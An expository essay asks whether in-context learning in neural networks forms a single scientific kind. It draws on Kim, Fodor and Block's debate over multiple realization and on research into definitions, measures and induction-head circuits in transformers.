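# Is In-Context Learning One Kind of Thing? Mechanisms, Architectures and the Generalizations They Share

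## In-context learning and the question whether it is one kind

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to improve at a task by using information in its input, without any change to its weights. Large language models are the best-known example. If a user gives a chatbot a few worked examples and then a new case, it will usually handle the new case the same way. Researchers have proposed several different internal mechanisms for this ability and have found it in networks with different architectures. This raises the question of whether "in-context learner" names one kind of thing or several kinds that behave alike.

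Take this prompt:

```
Peru -> Lima
Kenya -> Nairobi
Australia ->
```

The first two lines are demonstrations, the usual term for input-output examples in a prompt. There is no instruction, so to continue with "Canberra", a model has to infer from two pairs that the item on the right is the capital of the country on the left. Two pairs don't settle that, because Lima and Nairobi are also the largest cities in their countries, and on that reading the answer would be Sydney. A model that answers "Canberra" gets the fact from its training, and probably also the guess that lists like this one tend to be lists of capitals. The prompt provides only a hint about which question to answer. Training contributes much less when the lines pair invented words with invented labels, because the model can get the pairing only from the prompt.

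### What changes in the network and what stays fixed

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result, called its activation, to the next layer (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). Activations vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training has ended. Whatever a model learns from a prompt must therefore be held in its activations, and it is lost when the prompt is removed.

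Text enters a language model as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. During training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually did. The loss is zero if that probability was 1 and about 0.69 if it was 0.5. An optimization algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to lower this loss. When the model completes the prompt about capitals, no loss is computed and the weights don't change. The model produces a probability distribution in a single pass through the network, with the first token of "Canberra" near the top if the model gets it right.

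Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and refines that vector layer by layer. At each layer, each of several attention heads computes how relevant every earlier token is to the current one, then mixes in information from those positions in proportion. This is how a model can connect "it" with "class" in Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy". Earlier positions stay available, which matters for in-context learning. At the last line of the prompt, a transformer can still look up "Peru" and "Lima" at their own positions. However, the memory it needs and the work per new token grow with the length of the text.

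A state-space model keeps no such record. It reads the text in order and carries forward a state, an array of numbers whose size stays the same however long the text runs. In the simplest form the update is

$$h_t = A\,h_{t-1} + B\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C\,h_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the current input, $h_t$ the state, $y_t$ the output, and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are matrices. Mamba, the best-known language model of this type, computes parts of the update from the current input, so that what it keeps depends on what it is reading. When Mamba gets to "Australia", the earlier pairs survive only as traces in the state, and if a later step has overwritten "Lima", there is nowhere left to look it up. State-space models belong to the wider family of recurrent networks, all of which update a running state at every step. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, draw the contrast in statistical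 terms. On their account a transformer learns in context non-parametrically, much as a statistician might predict straight from stored data points, whereas modern recurrent models fit a set of inner parameters as they read. (Those inner parameters are part of the state. The trained weights don't move.)

### Where the term came from

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) popularized the term "in-context learning" in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which presented OpenAI's GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights. They described language-model training as two nested loops. In the outer loop, training adjusts the weights over many texts, and the model acquires a broad range of skills. In the inner loop, which they called in-context learning, the model uses those skills during a single pass over a single text to adapt to whatever task the text contains.

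Brown and colleagues measured in-context learning by giving GPT-3 an instruction with no demonstrations (zero-shot), one demonstration (one-shot), or as many as would fit in its 2,048-token window, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 68.0% to 71.2% across the three settings, with no change to the weights. In a footnote, they wrote that their terms should stay neutral on whether the model learns new tasks from scratch at inference time or only recognizes patterns it saw in training. The term therefore originally described where adaptation happens, but not how. Later usage has often been narrower. For example, *When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) defines in-context learning as learning a task from a few demonstrations, which excludes the zero-shot case that Brown and colleagues had included.

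In-context learning first appeared in recurrent networks, before it had that name. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trace their method to work that Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues published in 2001. Hochreiter's group trained a recurrent network on a long series of related prediction problems, each with a different underlying function. At every step the network received a new input and the correct answer to the previous one. After enough training, the network got better at each new function as it saw more examples, even with its weights held constant. Researchers called this meta-learning, or learning to learn. Training slowly adjusts the weights across tasks, and the resulting network can then learn each task through a faster process of its own. Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*,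 sought the same ability in networks with an extra memory for storing new information quickly, and their network could make accurate predictions after only a few samples.

Wang and colleagues extended the idea to learning from reward. One of their test problems was the two-armed bandit, in which a player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines with different unknown payout probabilities and tries to find the better one without wasting too many pulls on the other. They trained a small recurrent network, with 48 units, on 20,000 such pairs, with 100 pulls per pair, then froze its weights and tested it on 300 new pairs. Averaged over the best five of 100 training configurations, the frozen network lost less reward than two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this problem. When the network no longer received the reward from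 its last pull as input, performance fell to chance. Because the weights were frozen, the network's improvement during testing had to come from information in its input.

So in-context learning was never limited to transformers or to language, and anyone generalizing about in-context learners also has to account for this older group.

### Three definitions in use

Writers use "in-context learning" in at least three senses, and a generalization about it has to cover different systems and behaviours depending on which sense is meant.

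The most common measure of in-context learning is accuracy on few-shot tasks. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared 12 transformers on 19 tasks, with 100 prompts per task. Each prompt contained ten demonstrations and one query, and the score was how often the model produced the right output. This score is easy to interpret and close to what users care about, but a high one does not show that the demonstrations improved performance much. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no demonstrations and 85.0 in the few-shot setting. To find out what the demonstrations contributed, one has to subtract the score without them, which here leaves 3.5 points.

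Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used a measure that needs no list of tasks. Later tokens in a text are easier to predict than earlier ones, because there is more to go on, and a model that makes good use of context should show a larger drop in loss from early to late. Writing $\ell_i$ for the loss on the $i$-th token,

$$\text{token-loss difference} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell_{50} - \ell_{500}\right],$$

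where the average runs over many texts. Olsson and colleagues subtracted the other way round and called the result an in-context learning score; Yin and Steinhardt reversed the sign, so that higher is better, and supplied the name "token-loss difference". To give a feel for the units, a difference of 0.4 would mean that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about one and a half times the probability it gives the correct 50th. The two positions are somewhat arbitrary, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge. Their models read 512 tokens at a time, so the 500th is near the end, and by the 50th a reader can usually tell what language the text is in and what sort of document it is. Other choices did not change their conclusions. They also name the measure's main drawback, which is that it lumps together everything a model does with context and isolates no particular behaviour.

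The third definition is much wider. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, hold that any sequence task in which context non-trivially lowers the loss elicits some kind of in-context learning. Suppose a system receives observations $o_1, o_2, \ldots$ and must produce a prediction or an action at each step $t$. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution from which the sequences come, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, and $\pi^*$ the best possible policy given the inputs in its brackets. The task is non-trivial if

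$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(\pi^*(o_1, \ldots, o_t)\right)\right] < \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(\pi^*(o_t, t)\right)\right].$$

The formula is meant to say that the best policy with the whole history does better than the best policy that sees only the current observation and the time. The inequality printed in the paper is reversed and would give the lower loss to the policy without context. This must be a slip, since Lampinen and colleagues stipulate that lower loss means better performance and introduce the formula by saying that the policy with context can outperform the other. Both policies are given the time index $t$ to exclude systems that always output the same fixed series, such as the alphabet. Such a system needs only its position in the series and learns nothing from its input.

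This inequality is a condition on tasks. It compares the best possible policies, so it shows that the context contains useful information. It does not show whether a given network uses that information. Lampinen and colleagues expect training on such a task to produce some in-context learning, but they add that how far it generalizes depends on the data and the network.

The definitions classify some cases differently. The prompt about capitals counts as few-shot learning and as in-context learning in the broad sense, but it ends long before its 50th token, so the token-loss difference cannot measure it directly. Lampinen and colleagues count a model's handling of the sentence "Boys who Fred chases feed cats" as a simple case of in-context learning. Language models from the early 1990s could already use "boys" to predict a plural verb, despite the distraction of "Fred chases". This is not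 a few-shot task, and it should add almost nothing to the token-loss difference, because a model has the start of its current sentence to work with at both the 50th and the 500th token. Over a long article about prehistoric art, a model can get steadily better at predicting which words will appear. This improvement counts as in-context learning under the broad definition, and the token-loss difference measures it, but few-shot accuracy does not.

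The broad definition may admit too much. It covers a task in which a network receives one item and outputs it again after a delay, which Lampinen and colleagues concede hardly seems to count as learning. They defend including it because a network trained on the task can store and reproduce items that were not in its training data, and because no sharp line separates this from using a newly defined word correctly, which most people would call learning. This is a fair point about where to draw the line, but it does not show that everything along the spectrum behaves alike, and they don't claim that it does. (De Wynter (2026), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, takes up the narrower question of whether few-shot prompting counts as learning and argues that mathematically it does.) The broad usage has caught on to some extent. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning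 and Activation Steering* (2025) uses the term for abilities such as picking up an unfamiliar language without demonstrations. Behrouz and colleagues extend it further and treat pretraining itself as in-context learning, with the whole training set as the context. This drops the condition that the weights stay fixed, and with it the contrast that Brown and colleagues introduced the term to draw.

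The choice of measure also matters for research. Yin and Steinhardt disabled different parts of the same model and found that few-shot accuracy and token-loss difference did not change together.

### Does a finding about one system carry over to the next?

Two systems can meet the same definition of in-context learning by different means. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a test in *From Copying to Composition* that distinguishes two of them. Each prompt defines endings for invented words, such as "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then shows three of the four combinations (small and one, small and many, big and one) and asks for the fourth, big and many, on the new word "wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak". Copying the endings of the most similar demonstration, which combines "big" with "one", gives "wug-or-um". In an ordinary few-shot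 test, both procedures would tend to produce the same answer, so it would be hard to distinguish them by score.

Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one, and three fell in between. Size did not explain the split, since a Pythia model with 12 billion weights copied while a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion applied the definitions. Yang and colleagues also blocked the models' access to chosen parts of the prompt. In the copying Pythia models, hiding the ending in the closest demonstration had about twice the effect of hiding the word in the question that asked for "many". In the models that applied the definitions, hiding that word had several times the effect of hiding the ending. All of these models are transformers, yet someone who had studied only the Pythia models might have wrongly concluded that in-context learners answer from the nearest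 example.

In philosophy of science, a kind is a category whose members share enough that findings about some of them extend to the others. Copper is an example, because finding that a few samples conduct electricity gives reason to expect that the next one will too. *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms* (2008) contrasts kinds with gerrymandered categories, such as the objects currently in someone's visual field, where a finding about a few members gives little reason to expect the same of the rest.

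A predicate or generalization is projectible if observed cases confirm it for unobserved ones. The philosopher Nelson Goodman distinguished projectible predicates and generalizations from non-projectible ones, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) connects this distinction to his best-known puzzle. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before some future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but only "green" helps predict the color of the next one. Whether a generalization is projectible therefore depends on which property is projected and over which category, not just on how many cases confirm it.

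Multiple realization occurs when mechanisms that differ in relevant ways carry out the same function. The stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* is pain. Brain states might realize it in mammals, electronic states in a suitably programmed computer, and something else in an extraterrestrial. Whether a particular category is multiply realizable usually has to be investigated. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, memory probably is, but water is not.

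In-context learning looks like a candidate for the same treatment. Suppose two systems both learn in context, but one looks up earlier tokens while the other updates a compressed state, or one recognizes a familiar task while the other fits a new rule. Does a finding about the first give any reason to expect the same of the second? It might, because training rewarded both for using context. Wang and colleagues also note that the procedure their network acquired was fitted to the family of tasks it had trained on, and this could well be true of other in-context learners, whatever their mechanisms. But the finding might not carry over, since the Pythia result did not hold even in another transformer. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim was pessimistic about the general case. He held that multiple realization leaves psychological kinds "disqualified as proper scientific kinds", a view McClamrock quotes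 and disputes in *Emergence Unscathed*.

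## Kim's argument against multiply realized kinds, and the replies

Kim was writing against philosophers who had drawn a more optimistic conclusion from multiple realization. In the 1960s, some philosophers identified every type of mental state with a type of brain state. Hilary Putnam objected in 1967 that for pain this would require a single physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all have when in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one mental state without such a match is enough to refute the theory, because the theory was meant to cover every mental state. Putnam and others concluded that pain should be defined by its role, meaning its typical causes and effects, whatever physical state fills that role.

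Jerry Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the point to economics and the other sciences above physics. His example was Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. If two kinds of money have the same face value, people hoard the kind with the higher intrinsic value and spend the other. Some payments involve strings of wampum, some dollar bills, and some signing a check. Each payment is a physical event and obeys the laws of physics. But a physical description that covered all of them would be a long list of unlike things joined by "or", and Fodor thought it would take "an accident on a cosmic scale" for such a list to match a category of physics. He didn't see this as a problem, because economics needs categories that cut across those of physics. If economists recognized a separate kind of money for each material, they would have no general law left to state. The laws they do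 state have exceptions, which a lower-level science can explain case by case. Fodor expected psychology to stand in the same relation to neurology.

Someone who took this view of in-context learning could look for its laws without first identifying the circuits that implement it. The Pythia models that copied the nearest example would then be an exception for lower-level research to explain, not a reason to abandon the category.

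Fodor's argument was weakest in explaining why "wampum or dollar bills or checks or ..." could not count as a physical kind to which money reduces. He answered that "or" does not preserve lawfulness. It is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and a law that friction produces heat, but hardly a law that sunlight-or-friction produces carbohydrates-or-heat. This seems right about the example, but Fodor had no independent account of what is wrong with such lists. He defined kinds as the categories that appear in laws, held that laws connect kinds, and admitted that he didn't know how to break out of the circle.

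### Jade, pain and the next case

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, supplied the missing account and then used it to argue against Fodor. He started from projectibility, which he treated as a mark of scientific laws. "All the coins in my pockets are copper" lacks it because finding that one coin is copper is no evidence that the others are, even though a person can verify the claim by checking every coin.

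Now take "Jade is green". Jade is in fact two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose millions of jade samples have been green, and we then discover that all of them were jadeite. The samples still strongly support "Jadeite is green", but they are no evidence about nephrite. So they don't confirm "Jade is green" in the normal way, even though every sample was green jade.

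The philosopher Ned Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, illustrates the logic with a medical example. Suppose 50,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis have taken ibuprofen, and it helped all of them. Each of these patients also has arthritis or lupus. If their records confirmed that ibuprofen helps everyone with arthritis or lupus, they would also confirm that it helps people with lupus, because the first claim entails the second. But the data include no lupus patients. If evidence about one kind of thing always confirmed claims about everything that is either that kind or another, researchers could confirm claims about things they had never examined.

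One objection is that "All emeralds are green" is also a claim about an either-or category, since every emerald is either African or non-African, and this doesn't count against the claim. Kim agrees that a category isn't defective just because it can be described with "or". He replies that African and non-African emeralds resemble each other in the ways that matter to their color, whereas we have no such assurance about jadeite and nephrite.

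Pain, Kim argues, is in the same position as jade. Suppose the neural state $N_h$ realizes pain in humans, $N_r$ in reptiles and $N_m$ in Martians, and nothing else can. Then, as a matter of natural law,

$$\text{a creature is in pain} \iff \text{it is in } N_h \text{ or } N_r \text{ or } N_m.$$

Fodor says the list on the right is too mixed to be a kind. Kim asks why pain should be any less mixed, since it occurs in exactly the same physically possible cases as the items on that list. His test case is the generalization that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. Suppose psychologists have confirmed this thoroughly in humans. It holds in humans because of how the human brain is wired. Martians are wired differently, so the human data give no reason to expect it to hold for them.

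Kim also offers a direct argument, with these premises:

1. **Physical realization.** A mental state occurs only when suitable physical conditions are present, and psychological regularities hold because of regularities among those conditions.
2. **Causal inheritance.** Each instance of a mental state has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realizes it on that occasion. To deny this, Kim says, is to believe in causal powers that emerge by magic.
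3. **Causal individuation.** Things belong to one scientific kind insofar as they have similar causal powers.
4. **Multiple realization.** The physical states that realize a given mental state differ in their causal powers.

Kim concludes that instances of pain with different realizers belong to different kinds, and that pain as such is not a scientific kind. He thinks the two arguments are connected, because causal powers involve laws and laws have to be projectible, but he concedes that he has not worked out the connection.

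On Kim's view, there can still be a science of human pain and another of reptile pain. A general psychology would be all of these joined together, much as a theory of jade could only be a theory of jadeite plus a theory of nephrite. "Psychology remains scientific, though perhaps not a science," as Kim puts it. People can still use the word "pain", as they use "jade" and "table", because they can share a concept that picks out no kind in nature. If realizers vary from one person to the next, the kinds are narrower still, and Kim considers it fortunate that humans are alike enough for a human psychology. The equivalent for in-context learning would be a separate theory for each group of networks that work the same way, with no further theory of in-context learners in general.

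How much of this applies to a given category depends on whether its realizers are heterogeneous. Kim suggests in a footnote that two kinds are heterogeneous if and only if their disjunction is not a kind. On that definition, showing that two mechanisms differ is not enough to show that they are heterogeneous, because African and non-African emeralds also differ even though emeralds are a kind. One has to find out whether what is true of one mechanism can be expected of the other. Kim's argument explains what goes wrong when it can't, but it cannot show that pain or in-context learning is such a case.

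### One realizer, many classifications

McClamrock found a gap in the numbered premises, so they do not settle the matter without such an investigation. Kim infers from causal inheritance that instances of a mental state with the same realizer must go into one kind, and instances with different realizers into different kinds. This could mean that *some* causal classification divides them that way, or that *every* causal classification does. Causal inheritance supports at most the first claim, but Kim's conclusion needs the second, which McClamrock argues is false. For example, astronomers who study orbits classify bodies by mass, position and motion. They ignore what the bodies are made of and whether anything lives on them, though those facts also affect what a body can do.

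His example from computing is closer to the present subject. While a program runs, the machine may move a variable from one memory address to another, from fast memory to disk, or from a compressed format to an uncompressed one. At the hardware level, the states that hold the variable may share nothing that distinguishes them from the states that hold other variables. A programmer who wants to know why the program printed the wrong total still has to treat them as one variable. This works because the more abstract description leaves out most of what each physical state can do and keeps the part that matters to the program.

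This defeats the direct argument. The principle of causal individuation requires only *similar* causal powers, and two states can be similar in the powers relevant to one science while differing in the rest. But it does not answer the worry about jade. Being able to classify things more abstractly is no evidence that findings about some of them will carry over to the others, and McClamrock concedes that jadeite and nephrite probably don't form an interesting causal category. He calls jade a "degenerate case" and complains that Kim has no other example outside psychology. He thinks the established sciences, from genetics to the physics of waves, supply plenty of categories within which findings do carry over.

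### Why pain might not be like jade

Part of Fodor's 1997 reply to Kim, as Block reports it, was that jade is a closed disjunction. Only the substances that are actually jade could have been jade, so the list ends with jadeite and nephrite. The list of things that could realize pain is open, because a silicon creature could feel pain even if none actually does.

Block replies that this helps Kim, since an open-ended list gives even less assurance about the next item than a closed one. He seems to be right, but Fodor's distinction does show why a general law about pain would be worth having. A mineralogist can finish the job by testing both kinds of jade, whereas someone who studies an open category will keep meeting new members. In-context learning is an open category because engineers keep designing new network architectures, and even a complete set of findings about today's architectures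 would not cover the next one. But this is a reason to want a general law, and Fodor still has to show that there is one.

The reply also challenged Kim's assumption that if two predicates apply to exactly the same things in every physically possible case, either both are projectible or neither is. According to *Why is there anything except physics?* (Loewer, 2009), Fodor objected that confirmation depends on the predicates themselves and not just on what they apply to, so "pain" could be projectible even though the matching physical list is not. Kim had anticipated this objection in 1992 and thought it only showed where the problem lay. Block suggests that both need to distinguish what a person is justified in believing from what the evidence objectively supports. Someone who doesn't know that pain coincides with the list can be justified in a belief about one but not the other. But objective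 support should be the same for both, and it is what matters for predicting what the next creature or network will do.

Fodor's most interesting point was that economics, psychology and biology exist, which he took as evidence of "reliable macro-level regularities" with physically very mixed mechanisms underneath. He said he didn't know why there should be such regularities, an answer Loewer finds unsatisfying. Loewer distinguishes two ways to understand the independence of the higher sciences. On the stronger one, which he attributes to Fodor and considers "immensely implausible", their kinds and laws are additional basic facts about the world. On the weaker one, physics fixes all the laws, and the higher sciences describe patterns that physics generates and that we happen to be able to notice and study. If the weaker view is right, a regularity that holds across different mechanisms is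 not a brute fact, and it makes sense to ask what produces it.

Loewer borrows an example from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. In the early eighteenth century, John Arbuthnot went through 82 years of London birth records and found that boys outnumbered girls in every year. In principle, someone could account for all 82 years by tracing the physics and chemistry of each conception, but the pattern would still look like an enormous coincidence. The biologist R. A. Fisher explained it by arguing that natural selection favors an uneven sex ratio at birth under certain circumstances. His explanation gives a reason to expect the same pattern in the 83rd year, even though the conceptions differ in physical detail.

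According to Block, Kim can answer the appeal to the record by saying that psychologists are real scientists who study *human* psychology, which succeeds because humans share their realizers. Block finds this kind of answer implausible for economics and computer science, and it is hard to see which material the laws of money could be restricted to. So the record is decent evidence that some multiply realized categories support laws, but it doesn't show which ones do. Fodor professes not to know why any of them do, so he can't say whether a new one will.

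### Where similarity among realizers could come from

Block tried to fill this gap. He agrees with Kim that mixed lists don't project, but he doubts that the realizers of perception or thought are as mixed as both Kim and Fodor assume. One reason is what he calls the Disney Principle. In Disney films teacups talk and think, but in the real world the laws of nature limit what can do such things. He guesses that nothing made entirely of gas or liquid could think, since neither seems able to hold the necessary structure. Any limit on how a function can be carried out also makes the things that carry it out more alike.

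The other reason is that natural selection, learning and deliberate design all push different systems toward the same result. Unrelated animals have evolved eyes separately, and each eye has to get light to a sensitive surface without losing the information it carries. Selection by itself doesn't favor any particular way of doing this. But few materials are transparent enough, which has limited how eyes could evolve and made them similar in some respects that selection never favored directly.

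Block's best example is a finding by the psychologist Roger Shepard about generalization. Someone who has enjoyed an unfamiliar fruit will reach for another that looks like it. Let $d$ be the distance between two stimuli in an abstract psychological space, where similar stimuli lie close together. In all the data Shepard examined, the probability $g$ of treating the second stimulus like the first fell off approximately as

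$$g(d) \approx e^{-kd},$$

where $k$ is a positive constant that sets how fast it falls. The data included pigeons judging colors and people judging Morse code. Shepard also showed that, given a few simple assumptions about the environment and the creature's needs, a good engineer would build in just this curve. Block would expect it in the next evolved creature, and even in an artificial intelligence built for general purposes, whatever its mechanism.

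Other facts about perception depend on the hardware. When someone touches the cheek of a person who has lost a hand, that person may feel the touch on the missing hand, because the areas for the hand and cheek are next to each other in the sensory cortex and the cheek's inputs spread into the unused hand area. We shouldn't expect this of a creature whose brain is laid out differently. During the Second World War, US pilots in unpressurized planes felt pain in teeth that dentists had once worked on without anesthetic, which also looks like a by-product of human wiring.

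Block concludes that kindhood is relative and comes in degrees. Whether perception is a kind depends on what one wants to project. It is a good kind for Shepard's curve and a poor one for phantom hands, with many cases in between. Even jade may support weak projections, because any two things that look and behave alike are a little more likely to share something else. A million pieces of green jadeite may therefore give slight reason to expect nephrite to be green.

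This is the most useful reply to Kim for deciding particular cases, because it gives a reason why some findings carry over and a rough way of telling which. Block acknowledges its weaknesses. It is easy to make up a story about why selection must have favored a trait. One such story is that pain has to grab attention so that the sufferer deals with its cause, but a person running from a bear on a sprained ankle is better off ignoring the pain. Selection and design alone also tend to produce shallow similarities. Pens are designed not to dissolve in their own ink, but there is no deep science of pens. Deeper similarities have to come from limits on what can do the job, and Block says we don't know how strong those limits are for minds. Trained networks offer a better chance of finding out, because training plays the part of selection and researchers can vary the data, the loss and the architecture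 separately to see which similarities depend on each.

### How different do the realizers have to be?

All of these replies assume that the realizers really do differ. In *Multiple Realizations* (2000), the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro asked what that takes and arrived at a dilemma. Either the realizers differ too little to count as multiple, or they differ so much that the only laws they share are empty. Two pendulum clocks of the same design, one with brass gears and one with steel, differ too little. The metal makes no difference to how they keep time, so they share one way of keeping time in two materials. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch keep time by different means, which makes them a better candidate for multiple realization, but they seem to have nothing in common beyond keeping time, which is true of clocks by definition.

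The dilemma also applies to in-context learning. The same transformer running on two brands of chip is like the brass and steel clocks. A transformer that looks up earlier tokens and a state-space model that compresses them are more like the pendulum and the quartz crystal. The generalization "in-context learners do better with more context" is nearly true by definition.

Shapiro came to think that multiple realization is much rarer than philosophers had supposed, but still wanted to protect the sciences that seemed to depend on it. Rosenberg (2001), in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, replies that the process that produces multiple realization also ensures that the realizers differ in causally relevant ways. Selection acts on what a structure does, so different structures can survive it as long as they have the same useful effect. *Multiple realizations, diverse implementations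 and antireductionism* argues instead that one side of Shapiro's dilemma is harmless and the other begs the question. Its reason is that a case against reduction can rest on diverse implementations whether or not they amount to multiple realization in the strict sense.

A more direct reply is that Shapiro's dilemma has force only if realizers that differ in relevant ways can't share substantial laws, and sometimes they can. Pendulum clocks and quartz watches both drift, and for the same reason. Each counts the beats of its own oscillator, so small errors in the rate add up until somebody resets it. Drifting in this way isn't part of what it means to tell the time, since a sundial doesn't do it. Temperature is a weightier example. In a gas it is the average kinetic energy of freely moving molecules. In a solid the molecules can only vibrate within a lattice, and even a vacuum, with no molecules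 at all, can have a temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as an example of reduction domain by domain, which fits Kim's view. Yet heat flows from the hotter body to the colder one whichever of these realizers is involved, and that is a substantial law.

The clock example also shows how much depends on the choice of category, since drift is a law about timekeepers that count their own oscillations, not about timekeepers in general. Bechtel and Mundale (1999) made this sort of choice central in *Multiple realizability revisited*. They found that neuroscientists rely heavily on psychological function and comparison between species to identify brain areas. This practice ought to fail if pain or vision really had unrelated realizers in different animals, but it doesn't. Bechtel and Mundale argue that the appearance of multiple realization comes from describing psychological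 states and brain states at different grains. Philosophers describe the psychological state coarsely enough that a human and an octopus can both be in pain, but the brain state so finely that hardly any two brains match. If both were described at the same grain, the apparent multiple realization would mostly disappear.

*Testing Multiple Realizability* objects to their choice of evidence. Related species inherit corresponding brain structures from a common ancestor, so we should expect those structures to do the same job in the same way. Traits that evolved independently are the cases that could reveal multiple realization. This is a good objection, and it applies to networks too. Two transformers with nearly the same design and overlapping training data are like related species, so finding the same circuit in both is weak evidence about in-context learners in general. Comparing a transformer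 with a recurrent network is a better test, although they too may have learned from the same text.

Even so, anyone who claims multiple realization has to answer the charge of mismatched grain. In-context learning looks multiply realized if we define it as any drop in loss from context and then compare circuits head by head, but the variety disappears if we describe every mechanism as "using earlier tokens to predict later ones". There may be no neutral way to match the grain of the function to the grain of the mechanism. The blog post *What is "the grain problem"?* points out that the idea is clear enough for psychological functions, since vision, color vision and trichromatic vision form a series from coarse to fine, but that it's hard to say what the corresponding series would be for the biology. In practice, the grain has to depend on the purpose. If a finding concerns how accuracy changes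 with the number of demonstrations, the relevant differences between mechanisms are those that would change that curve.

### Three questions for a functional category

Kim's challenge and the replies to it leave three questions that one can put to any category defined by what its members do.

1. **Do the realizers differ in ways that matter to the function?** A different brand of chip doesn't count, and neither does a circuit that sits in layer 5 of one model and layer 9 of another but does the same work. To count, a difference has to affect how the system gets from input to output, at the grain of the finding under discussion. If there is no such difference, Kim's argument doesn't apply, and findings should carry over in the ordinary way.

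2. **Do non-trivial generalizations hold across the realizers?** Anything that follows from the definition of the category is trivial. The evidence has to come from more than one realizer, because a thousand experiments on one type of network are like a million pieces of jadeite. The answer may well be yes for one property and no for another, as it is for Shepard's curve and the phantom hand.

3. **Does something explain why they hold?** If two different mechanisms merely happen to agree, that is a weak reason to expect the same of a third. The explanation might be the structure of the task, the pressure of training, a limit on what any mechanism can do, or descent from a common design. It also determines how far the generalization reaches. If two architectures behave alike because they learned from the same kind of data, a network trained on other data may behave differently even if it has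 the same architecture as one of them.

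## Induction heads and task vectors in trained language models

Researchers have traced in-context learning in ordinary language models to two kinds of attention head. Induction heads copy whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared. Function-vector heads pass on a summary of the prompt's task. Both occur in the same networks, so a single model may have more than one way of learning in context.

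### How an induction head works

Take this sequence:

```
A 2 C 3 F 9 C
```

The natural continuation is 3, because 3 followed C earlier. A transformer can get there with two attention heads in different layers.

1. A *previous-token head* in an earlier layer attends, at every position, to the token just before and writes that token's identity into the current vector. The vector at "3" now contains both "3" and a record that the preceding token was C. Likewise, the vector at "2" has a record of A, and the vector at "9" a record of F.
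2. An *induction head* in a later layer operates at the last position, where the current token is C. It compares C with the records of preceding tokens. Only the record at "3" matches, so the head puts most of its attention there.
3. The induction head copies the identity of the token it attends to, which raises the probability of 3 as the next token.

Without the records from the first step, a head matching on C would attend to the earlier C itself and copy it, predicting C again. An ordinary transformer therefore needs at least two layers to form the circuit.

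The circuit applies a rule that doesn't depend on which tokens are involved. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, trained small transformers on sequences of random vectors, which had no fixed associations to memorize. Every model that solved the task had formed the two-head circuit, which appeared just as the loss dropped. When the researchers froze one model's attention layers and retrained only its input and output layers on images of handwritten characters, the model learned the new task quickly.

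### The 2022 hypothesis

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. They included a looser version of the circuit, which matches tokens that are similar but not identical. They identified induction heads by their behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens and measured in-context learning by the token-loss difference.

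Across 34 transformers, the token-loss difference rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models developed no induction heads and little in-context learning. The changes in individual predictions were also consistent with copying. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had come before "Dursley" until then.

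Two experiments went beyond this coincidence. A head decides where to attend by comparing a vector from the current position with a "key" vector $k_j$ from each earlier position $j$. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each head could mix in the key from one position back:

$$k'_j = \lambda\,k_j + (1-\lambda)\,k_{j-1},$$

where each head learns its own $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. This does the previous-token head's job inside a single layer. One-layer models now acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before. In the other experiment, they ablated heads in small trained models. Nearly all the in-context learning in small models built only from attention layers turned out to depend on induction heads.

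They rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium for small models that also have the usual non-attention layers, and medium but only correlational for large models. They did not ablate their full-scale models. They also suggested that the abrupt change might occur when a model first learns to combine layers, which would make other mechanisms possible at the same time. They warned that a constant token-loss difference doesn't imply a constant mechanism. Prediction of the 50th token keeps improving during training, so the model may need something new to maintain the difference. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that disabling a head in a finished model can show that the behavior depends on the head at that point, but not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop.

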